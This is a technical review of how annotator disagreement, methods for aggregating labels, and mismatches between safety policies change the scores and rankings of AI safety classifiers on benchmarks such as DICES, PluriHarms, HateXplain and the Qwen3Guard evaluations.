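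Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe overall. Two raters may therefore agree that a reply is unsafe for different reasons, one because it is hateful and the other because it promotes a brand. The questions also mix the two kinds of annotation, because they define each problem, as a rule would, but Aroyo and colleagues use the answers to study subjective opinions.

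In DICES-350, just over 60 percent of the individual crowd ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and 6 percent were "unsure". The dataset also has labels from in-house experts, who write guidelines for raters. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of the conversations, so a classifier that matched the experts perfectly would be 66 percent accurate against the crowd's labels. When the two differed, the experts were usually stricter. The experts alone labeled 30 percent of all conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone labeled 4 percent unsafe.

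Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES together and found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they held other traits constant. Differences appeared mainly in combinations of the two. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and the estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared how much DICES-350 raters agreed with members of their own demographic group and with everyone else. They measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and used a similar measure for pairs from different groups. White men scored 0.22 among themselves and 0.17 with others. They also chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed less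 with one another (0.07) than with outsiders (0.13). White men were the only group whose ratio of inside to outside agreement remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Latine women agreed most with one another, but their alpha was only 0.24, so a rater's demographic group is a weak guide to how that person will judge a particular conversation.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is sincere. Information about individual raters may help. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's moral values or rating habits predicted safety labels better than broad demographic categories did, but notes that such information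 is costly to collect.

### PluriHarms

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected that kind of information, concentrating on prompts people were likely to disagree about. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Other models identified the harmful actions, the effects and the human values at stake in each version. An algorithm then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to cover a wide range of topics, with a target of 64 percent from the middle three levels of harm.

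One hundred Americans then rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers set a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Participants used their own values to rate prompts between those extremes, so PluriHarms records opinions. The ratings rose with the intended level of harm, with a correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range up to fairly high levels. One divisive prompt asked which tools or objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

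The content of a prompt predicted ratings far better than the rater's traits did. Prompt features explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Signs of harm to children, self-harm or crime raised the ratings, while features such as psychological or social harm were associated with lower ones.

Personal traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. Participants who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

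Some traits affected how much weight people gave to particular harms. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation affected how much signs of harm to children raised people's ratings, and people who valued authority and power more reacted more strongly to sexual content. These effects were statistically significant but small. Li and colleagues take them as evidence that disagreement is systematic. That is supported for some of the disagreement, but the measured traits don't explain most of the differences between people.

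A person's earlier ratings were more useful. Li and colleagues gave models ratings of 100 prompts and had them predict ratings of the other 50. The personalised version used one participant's ratings, and the consensus version used the average across all participants. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.20 corresponds to 20 points on the original scale.

| Method | Error with one person's ratings | Error with average ratings |
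|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown example ratings | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5, shown example ratings | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written profile of the rater's values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 0.311 | 0.361 |

Giving GPT-4.1 example ratings from the individual participant instead of average ratings reduced its error by 23 percent, from about 25 points to 20. The average ratings hardly helped, since the error was about 26 points with no examples. Part of the gain from personalisation may come from learning that one participant rates everything higher than another, rather than which harms that participant cares about. The gain would probably be smaller on everyday messages, fewer of which are borderline than the prompts in PluriHarms. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data do not show how consistent people's own ratings are, or how much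 of the remaining error a better model could remove.

WildGuard's yes-or-no answers had an error of 0.403, worse than the 0.386 from random guesses. It could still be a useful classifier, because its answers have to be 0 or 1 and are therefore far off whenever a person gives a prompt a middling rating. When Li and colleagues used WildGuard's probability of "unsafe" instead, the error fell to 0.364.

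### Working out each annotator's policy

A benchmark builder may know that an annotator is strict without knowing which rule the annotator follows. Oesterling and colleagues try to recover that rule from the labels alone, because people often misreport their reasons and written explanations take time to collect.

Their method has four steps:

1. List concepts that matter for safety. GPT-4o picked out relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies labelled safe or unsafe. After merging similar items, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
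2. Record which concepts appear in each text, without saying whether they make it harmful.
3. Fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. It assumes that a text is safe unless certain concepts count against it. One version adds up weights for the concepts present. The other learns rules, such as "unsafe if the text contains both X and Y".
4. Compare the models of two annotators to find concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

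Oesterling and colleagues had five language models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, label BeaverTails items about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the samples. BeaverTails has no detailed annotation guidelines, which left plenty of room for disagreement. The researchers suggest relabelling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, but this is a rough guess because it assumes people would disagree at least as much as language models do.

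The first of three checks on the method measured how well it predicted labels for texts it had not seen. On BeaverTails, the version with weights matched between 73 and 82 percent of the language models' labels and 90 percent of the dataset's original human labels. The version with rules was similarly accurate overall, but it caught only 47 percent of the texts that one Qwen model had labeled unsafe. A policy recovered this way can therefore leave out much of what an annotator labels unsafe.

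The researchers also tested the method on differences they had planted. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method correctly found that only the first copy relied on drug-related concepts and only the second on weapon-related concepts.

Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that seemed to have caused the label. If those concepts were the real reason, the annotator should now call the text safe. The predictions matched the annotators' new labels on most of the edited texts. But some edits only added a disclaimer, so they did not test the concepts properly.

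Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the human raters of DICES-350 and compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels. Some raters had called conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so this looks like a mistake. However, the analysis covers all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, so some of the mistakes may be theirs. This kind of mistake makes a rater stricter, so it also cannot explain why the experts were usually stricter than the crowd.

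Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to unclear policy, since the instructions do not specify whether such replies are acceptable.

They also compared demographic groups to look for differing values. In one conversation, for example, a user said the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and then steered the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object to this response. This is weak evidence of a generational difference in values, because it comes from a single conversation and Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant age effect in the same dataset. The pool had so few White millennials that an apparent age difference could also reflect race.

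The method is best at finding consistent misreadings, when the instructions are clear enough to show that the annotator broke them. It cannot detect random slips, because they follow no rule. It also cannot reliably separate unclear wording from differing values, and Oesterling and colleagues concede that it shows what annotators disagree on but not why. A rater who flags every change of subject may be filling a gap in the policy, or may believe that a chatbot should correct falsehoods. To find out which, a benchmark builder could state in the instructions that changing the subject is acceptable, have the same rater label the conversations again, and ask separately whether the rater agrees with the new rule.

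## One label per item or the full spread of judgments

When several annotators judge an item, a benchmark builder can reduce their judgments to one reference label or keep them all. This choice can change which classifier scores higher, even when the judgments are the same.

### Ways to reach a single label

Majority vote is the most common way to reduce several judgments to one label. *CrowdAgent* (2025), which describes a system for managing annotators, notes that majority vote treats them all as equally reliable. Wallace, Cai and colleagues describe it as optimal when annotators are unbiased domain experts, which many crowdworkers are not. A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. Ties need a rule as well. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with several language models, breaks them alphabetically,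 which would presumably turn a five-to-five split between "safe" and "unsafe" into "safe".

An any-flag rule labels an item unsafe if even one annotator objects. This suits a builder who thinks harm is easy to overlook and false alarms do little damage. But the rule becomes stricter as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently flags 5 percent of harmless items by mistake, a panel of three will mislabel 14 percent of them and a panel of ten will mislabel 40 percent.

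In expert adjudication, a reviewer decides the disputed items. This assumes that the policy has a right answer and that the reviewer can find it. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and they agreed on 85.5 percent. The researchers sent 4,964 cases to adjudication, including 932 where the annotators had agreed but a model's assessment differed. A builder who adjudicates only disputes between annotators would not review such cases, and any mistakes the annotators shared would stay in the benchmark.

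Other builders weight annotators by their estimated reliability. The best-known method, the Dawid–Skene model, starts with a guess at the true labels and estimates how often each annotator matches them. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. In a simple version for yes-or-no labels, an annotator who is right with probability *a* gets a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time gets 2.2 and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, so one 90 percent annotator outweighs five 60 percent annotators.

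The gain can be small even when every item has a true answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who sorted shop products, then trained classifiers on the combined labels. With three votes per product, weighting by reliability gave almost the same results as majority vote. With seven votes, weighting raised F1 by 0.6 points, and the Dawid–Skene model added another 0.6.

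Weighting annotators by reliability carries a further risk for harm judgments, because an annotator who sincerely disagrees with most of her colleagues will look unreliable and lose weight on other items too. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) chose not to filter annotators by reliability in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* because doing so would impose a view of whose judgments are valid.

### How a change of rule reverses a ranking

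Suppose ten annotators judge five requests to a chatbot. Two classifiers, X and Y, estimate the probability that each request is unsafe, and both use a threshold of 0.5.

| Request | "Unsafe" votes out of 10 | X's probability | Y's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for poisoning a neighbour's dog | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A joke about a colleague's accent | 7 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A bayonet charge for a war novel | 4 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
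| A list of cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed | 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

X flags the first two requests and Y flags the first three. Their F1 scores depend on the rule:

| Rule | Requests labelled unsafe | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Dog, joke | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Any flag | Dog, joke, novel, cleaning products | 0.67 | 0.86 |
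| Adjudication by an expert who reads the policy as banning depictions of killing | Dog, joke, novel | 0.80 | 1.00 |

X ranks higher under majority vote, and Y ranks higher under the other two rules. The ranking changes because the annotators disagree on some requests. In a larger benchmark, a single item would rarely matter this much, but a strict classifier and a lenient one could differ on hundreds of such items in the same direction.

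How a builder handles disagreement also affects which model they choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million public comments. The model selected by the usual single-label method performed as much as 34 percent worse than the one selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable answer.

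### Scoring against the label distribution

A builder can instead keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. One way to score a classifier against it is cross-entropy. For yes-or-no labels, with *p* as the share of annotators who said "unsafe" and *q* as the classifier's probability, it is:

cross-entropy = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Lower scores are better. On the joke, where *p* is 0.7, X's probability of 0.90 scores 0.76 and Y's 0.75 scores 0.62. Over the five requests, X averages 0.50 and Y averages 0.41. The lowest possible average is 0.36, which a classifier would get if its probabilities equalled the annotators' shares. Y is therefore closer to the spread of opinion. X matches every majority label but scores worse because it assigns near-certain probabilities to requests that divide people.

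Bisharat and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators rated each comment as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1 percent of the comments. The researchers trained one model on majority labels and an otherwise identical one on label distributions. The two performed almost equally well against the majority labels, with F1 scores of 0.685 and 0.696. The researchers then compared each model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each level, using the Brier score, which adds up squared differences, so lower is better. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.294, and the one trained on distributions scored 0.155.

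Much of that gap came from overconfidence. Bisharat and colleagues rescaled the first model's probabilities after training, using a formula with 12 adjustable numbers, and its Brier score fell to 0.144. A poor score against a distribution may therefore be improved without retraining, and a classifier with such a score may still have learned something about which content divides people.

Reliable distributions also require many annotators. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used the ratings in DICES to simulate a model that answered as the raters did and a worse one with 30 percent of its answers altered at random. They needed at least 5,000 ratings (40 per conversation) to tell the two models apart by accuracy, but only 1,000 (100 for each of ten conversations) when they compared distributions. Ten conversations,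 however, are too few to cover a harm policy. On a dataset of social media comments, accuracy worked best with a single rating per comment, so the best number of annotators depends on the test.

### Correcting a score for disagreement

Cross-entropy scores a classifier's probabilities, but people experience its decisions. In the example, X is ahead again, with decisions that match 41 of the 50 individual judgments to Y's 39. No classifier could match more than 41, because X's decision agrees with the majority on every request.

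Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed this kind of count into a correction for standard metrics. They wanted to penalize a classifier for contradicting people's settled opinions but not their slips. Their method has four steps:

1. Find how often annotators contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. If this share is *r*, the chance *f* that any one answer differs from the annotator's usual answer follows from *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*).
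2. Remove the expected slips from the votes. On Civil Comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time on comments that split them about six to four, so *f* is about 0.18. The correction turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35.
3. Draw at least ten new labels for each item from the corrected shares.
4. Calculate the usual metric against those labels.

The researchers applied this to the ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A popular toxicity model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The score of a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label also fell to 0.73, from 1.00. On a standard image-recognition task, where people seldom disagree, such a classifier still had an accuracy of 91 percent.

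The imaginary classifier's accuracy is the highest any classifier could achieve, but its ROC AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues present both as upper limits. A classifier could score higher on ROC AUC by ranking comments by the share of annotators who object, which is impossible with yes-or-no majority labels. The correction is also partial. On 577 comments for which the researchers had repeated answers from the same people, it closed about 27 percent of the accuracy gap between the raw labels and the annotators' usual answers.

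### Predicting individual annotators

Neither a distribution nor a corrected score shows who disagrees. If 40 percent of annotators call a comment toxic, those annotators could be a random mix of people or nearly all the women on the panel.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a comment. The model works much like a film recommendation system, combining the comment's text with the annotator's past ratings and demographic groups. A user specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median of those averages.

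Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's implicit juries and changed 14 percent of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

Jury learning still produces a single verdict, but the user has to choose openly whose judgments count. A model predicts how each juror would rate the comment, because the jurors have not read it. Most of them rated only about 20 comments, so the predictions may depend heavily on their demographic groups, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found that such groups were a weak guide to individual judgments in DICES.

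To predict how individual annotators would label an item, a builder must record who gave each label. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, compared a model trained on label distributions with two systems that imitated separate annotators. On a hate speech dataset with anonymous annotators, the distribution model had a cross-entropy of 0.76, against 0.97 and 1.24 for the other two. Guessing equal probabilities for all three labels would give 1.10, assuming natural logarithms, so the last system did worse than guessing. On abusive conversations with eight identified annotators, the distribution model did worst, with 0.98 against 0.68 and 0.62 for the others. The second dataset was also much smaller, which Xu and colleagues think hurt the distribution model.

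### The boundary between hate and offence

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) examines what majority voting does to HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6 percent), they were split only between hate speech and offensive.

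The researchers attribute this to different personal thresholds for hate. Annotators also marked the words that justified their labels, and 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had marked substantially overlapping words. That makes careless reading a less likely explanation, though an unclear definition of hate could produce the same pattern. The paper's statistical test is weaker support, because it shows that annotators disagreed most often on posts with an "offensive" majority, which is unsurprising when "offensive" falls between the other two categories.

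Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three models and compared their answers with the majority labels:

| Model trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in its errors at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Label distributions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual annotators' labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

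They conclude that better training cannot solve the problem and that builders should change the annotation, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But the majority of three votes is an unreliable standard for disputed posts. If 60 percent of people would call a post hateful and 40 percent offensive, three randomly chosen annotators will produce a majority for "offensive" 35 percent of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would be marked wrong on about a third of such posts. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the reference labels, and scoring against those labels gives a model little credit for learning the distribution of judgments. With only three annotators per post, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, a two-to-one split could also mean that one person misread the post.

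These disputes affect a safety benchmark only if its policy treats hate and offensive language differently. All 405 posts are contested under a policy that prohibits only hate, but unanimously unsafe under one that prohibits both.

### Model confidence and human disagreement

Collecting many judgments is expensive, so it would help if a classifier's own uncertainty showed where people disagree. Bisharat and colleagues found that their cyberbullying model's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying contested comments (ROC AUC 0.54). Two studies from October 2026 looked for better signals.

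Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments, a sample weighted towards contested ones. The model gave a probability for each of ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the comment was toxic. Yadav used the model's uncertainty about toxicity to identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. The ROC AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments that split the raters.

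Six of the other questions covered kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Yadav measured how undecided the model was across those six, and this signal reached 0.75. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets reached only 0.52. The six-question method also fell to 0.52 on another dataset, which covered hate speech, so it seems to work only when the questions match what people disagree about. Some specialist models did not need the six questions. On a smaller sample, the confidence of Google's Perspective API reached 0.75 on its own.

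Yadav also found that the comments people disagree about are not necessarily the ones a platform should send to human reviewers. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one. To minimize the harm from errors, a platform should remove any comment with more than a one-in-six chance of being toxic, so its closest decisions are near 17 percent rather than 50. In a simulation with this weighting, choosing comments for review by the model's plain confidence reduced the harm from errors, while choosing them by the six-question signal did about as well as choosing at random. Plain confidence worked partly by luck, because when the model gave a probability of 50 percent, only about 24 percent of raters had found the comment toxic, which is near the 17 percent cutoff.

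In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) measured disagreement among five copies of one language model, each instructed to emphasize either harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset and wrote a justification. The researchers sorted the items by whether at least four copies agreed and whether their justifications were similar. They expected people to disagree most about items where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions.

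This signal had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement. It identified the most disputed quarter of items with a ROC AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the copies' votes and 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence. When all five copies had the same instructions, the advantage over comparing their justifications disappeared.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more on those items than on items where the copies agreed for different reasons. Average human disagreement was 0.59 and 0.34 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies agreed for similar reasons on only 41 items, so the difference needs a larger test. Wawer and Chudziak also acknowledge that their method cannot identify why people disagree. The signals from both studies can help choose items for extra annotation, but neither is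 accurate enough to replace the annotators.

### Arguments for single labels and for distributions

The practical argument for single labels is that a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree about it. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues object to distribution scores for this reason, pointing out that a model could reproduce the annotators' split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject.

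Supporters of distributions can reply that any decision needs a cutoff, and Guerdan and colleagues call choosing it a policy determination. With the shares from the example, an app for children could block every request that at least two in ten annotators call unsafe, while a tool for novelists could require six in ten. A builder who publishes only majority labels fixes the cutoff for everyone who uses them. But the share of annotators who object is a poor measure of how bad something is. Nine in ten may mildly dislike a swear word, while only one in ten may recognize a coded threat.

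Single labels also make sense when a policy has a right answer, because a distribution would preserve the annotators' mistakes. Bisharat and colleagues would respond that rules do not remove all disagreement, since their annotators had a rubric and were still rarely unanimous. They take this disagreement as a sign that severity is subjective. But their rubric gave only one example comment for each level, and more detailed rules, like those in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, might have settled many of the Instagram cases.

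Some developers combine the approaches. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Polish, trains them on the percentage of annotators who chose each harm category. For testing, it counts a text as belonging to a category if at least 60 percent of annotators chose that category. The developers leave out agreement statistics because they think using them means assuming a single correct label. But those statistics would help readers judge whether the percentages reflect considered opinions or careless answers.

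Adjudicated labels are better for testing whether classifiers apply a written rule, provided that the builder reports separately on items the rule cannot settle. The full distribution of judgments is more informative for testing how users would react. A builder who publishes every individual judgment lets others calculate both.

### Judgments made under different policies

A label distribution describes how one group of people applied one set of instructions. If nine in ten annotators say that the bayonet scene does not break a rule against encouraging violence, all ten might still say that it breaks a rule against depicting violence. The builder cannot derive the second distribution from the first, so they have to ask the annotators again under the new rule.

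Merging labels from several policies can make people appear to disagree when they do not. If equal numbers of annotators correctly applied each of these two rules, the merged data would show a 50–50 split on the bayonet scene, which would look like a deep conflict of values.

The same problem arises when developers combine the outputs of classifiers. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) labels requests and replies with Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL. It reserves the clearest "safe" and "unsafe" levels for unanimous verdicts and sorts the rest into three intermediate levels, treating disagreement as a sign that an item lies near the boundary. But some of those items may clearly violate one policy and be allowed by another. For example, Qwen3Guard's policy covers personal insults, but Llama Guard's does not. To separate such cases from borderline ones, developers would need to record the policy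 behind each judgment and calculate the share of each label separately for each policy.

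## What a policy mismatch does to scores and rankings

A classifier that follows its own policy perfectly can still lose points on a benchmark labeled under a different policy. The number of points it loses depends on how often the two policies disagree on the test items.

### The F1 ceiling

Suppose a classifier applies policy A perfectly, and a benchmark builder labels the same items under policy B. Let |A| be the number of items that A prohibits, |B| the number that B prohibits, and |A∩B| the number that both prohibit. The classifier flags |A| items, and the benchmark counts |A∩B| of those flags as correct. Therefore:

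precision = |A∩B| / |A|

recall = |A∩B| / |B|

F1 = 2 × |A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose that, of 1,000 items, 300 violate policy A, 200 violate policy B, and 180 violate both. A classifier that applies A perfectly but is scored against B's labels has a precision of 180/300 = 0.60, a recall of 180/200 = 0.90, and an F1 of 360/500 = 0.72. It cannot raise its F1 by applying A better, but a classifier that applies A less accurately could score higher if its errors happened to agree with B.

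Policies that differ only in strictness can also have this effect. If A prohibited everything B does plus 100 milder cases, the overlap would be 200 items and the ceiling would be 0.80.

A classifier with a broader policy than the benchmark's gets low precision and looks overcautious, while one with a narrower policy gets low recall and looks lax. In both cases, the classifier may be working exactly as its makers intended.

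### How a lead reverses

This example compares classifier P, which applies policy A perfectly, with classifier Q, which flags 200 items. Policy B prohibits 170 of those items, and policy A prohibits 150 of them.

| | F1 on B's labels | F1 on A's labels | Accuracy on B's labels | Accuracy on A's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.72 | 1.00 | 86% | 100% |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.60 | 94% | 80% |

Classifier Q scores higher on policy B's labels, and classifier P scores higher on policy A's. The totals also imply that Q flags 30 items that neither policy prohibits and misses 30 that both prohibit. P classifies all 60 of these items correctly under either policy, but Q still scores higher on B's labels.

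Relabelling a share *d* of the items can change one classifier's accuracy lead over another by at most 2*d*. If both classifiers gave the same answer on a relabelled item, the new label makes both right or both wrong, so the gap between them stays the same. If they gave different answers, one gains a correct answer and the other loses one, so the gap in correct answers changes by two.

In the example, A alone prohibits 120 items and B alone prohibits 20, so the policies disagree on 140 items. This makes *d* 14 percent and the limit 28 points. Q leads by 8 points on B's labels but trails by 20 on A's. This change of 28 points reaches the limit because P and Q gave opposite answers on all 140 items.

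A reader can use the limit to judge how fragile a lead is. Relabelling fewer than 5 percent of the items cannot erase a 10-point lead in accuracy, but relabelling slightly more than 1 percent could reverse a 2-point lead. A lead in F1 can change much more, because F1 does not count items that the classifier correctly lets pass. In the earlier example of 25 requests for violent fiction among 1,000 prompts, the new labels changed the accuracy lead by 5 points and the F1 lead by 22.

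### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label shows how strictness affects scores on real benchmarks. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on seven sets of English prompts, as reported in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B is a competing classifier with only one mode.

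| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

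The published average for Qwen3Guard is 90.0, three points ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The developers state that this average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which is loose mode for the first two and strict mode for the other five. If either mode is used for all seven, Qwen3Guard scores slightly lower than PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

The same choice changes the ranking of the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its published average of 88.1 is higher than those of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B and WildGuard (85.8), both more than ten times its size. With the mode fixed, it averages 84.7 (strict) or 84.6 (loose), below both.

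The published average of 90.0 estimates how Qwen3Guard would do if every operator chose the better mode. There is some justification for reporting it, since operators can choose the mode, and one who knows their own policy might well choose correctly. But operators have to choose in advance, whereas the developers could see which mode did better on the test labels. The developers also didn't give the competing classifiers a choice of modes.

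The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, one trained with the controversial label and one without it. The version without the label averages 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. The version with it averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark. The extra label did not improve the average in either mode alone, so the whole gain came from matching the mode to the benchmark. The developers conclude that inconsistent policies penalize classifiers with only two labels, and these figures support that conclusion.

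Qwen3Guard's modes can correct for only some kinds of mismatch. To create the "controversial" label, the developers split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and items the two models labelled differently became "controversial". The label therefore marks borderline items without recording which policy would prohibit them. An operator can use the modes to make Qwen3Guard stricter or more lenient overall, but not to make it strict about insults and lenient about violent fiction.

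### Why prompts are affected more than replies

Qwen3Guard has the highest average across seven sets of English replies in both strict and loose mode. The 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, and WildGuard is second with 79.9. The Qwen developers collected and labelled one of the seven sets themselves, a set of reasoning traces and replies. Without that set, Qwen3Guard still leads, but by less, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.3 in loose mode against WildGuard's 81.4.

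The developers suggest that benchmark builders disagree about which prompts to allow. Some allow borderline prompts, a "trust-but-verify" approach, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely. Others prefer to block risky prompts, even when the reply might have been harmless. Builders have less room to disagree about replies, because a reply already contains whatever help the chatbot gave.

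The scores fit this explanation. The two modes differ by 12 to 15 points on three of the prompt benchmarks, but by more than 2 points on only one of the reply benchmarks. However, the gap on replies would also be small if Qwen3Guard labelled few of them controversial. Two classifiers without modes provide separate evidence that the prompt benchmarks conflict. On OpenAI's test set, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 82.1 and WildGuard 72.1, but on Aegis ShieldGemma scores 70.3 and WildGuard 89.4. The two benchmarks also contain different prompts, so policy may not explain the whole reversal.

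The mode can matter even more outside English. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 85.0 in strict mode, ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's 80.9, but about 49 in loose mode.

The Chinese results illustrate a mismatch in categories. One of the three sets of Chinese prompts is the Qwen developers' own collection on politically sensitive topics, a category in their policy but not in most others. On this set, Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B scores 48.3, and no other competitor reaches 20. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard-Qwen-7B by almost 17 points in the published Chinese average. On the other two sets, translations of ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, it leads by about 5 points if its better mode is used for each set, and falls just behind if strict mode is used for both.

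### An audit of benchmark labels

Calculating a classifier's ceiling on a benchmark requires labeling the same items under both policies. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) did part of this work for several benchmarks in *CourtGuard*. CourtGuard is a system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's reply is unsafe, another defends the reply, and a third decides. All three receive relevant passages from a written policy.

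When CourtGuard's verdict conflicted with a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the item under policies from MLCommons and OpenAI. They changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.67 percent of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.44 percent in a sample from ToxicChat.

These percentages come from small samples. The ToxicChat figure is 39 of 270 items, and the BeaverTails figure of 14.67 percent is 22 of 150. The main text gives the BeaverTails sample size as 180, but only the appendix's figure of 150 fits the percentage, since no whole number of items out of 180 gives 14.67 percent. The sample sizes in the appendix also add up to the overall total of 1,785.

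The reviewers looked only at items on which CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark. They would have missed any items on which CourtGuard and the original annotators departed from the policy in the same way, so the true share of mismatched labels could be higher. The reviewers also judged CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labelling the items independently, which may have made them more likely to agree with CourtGuard.

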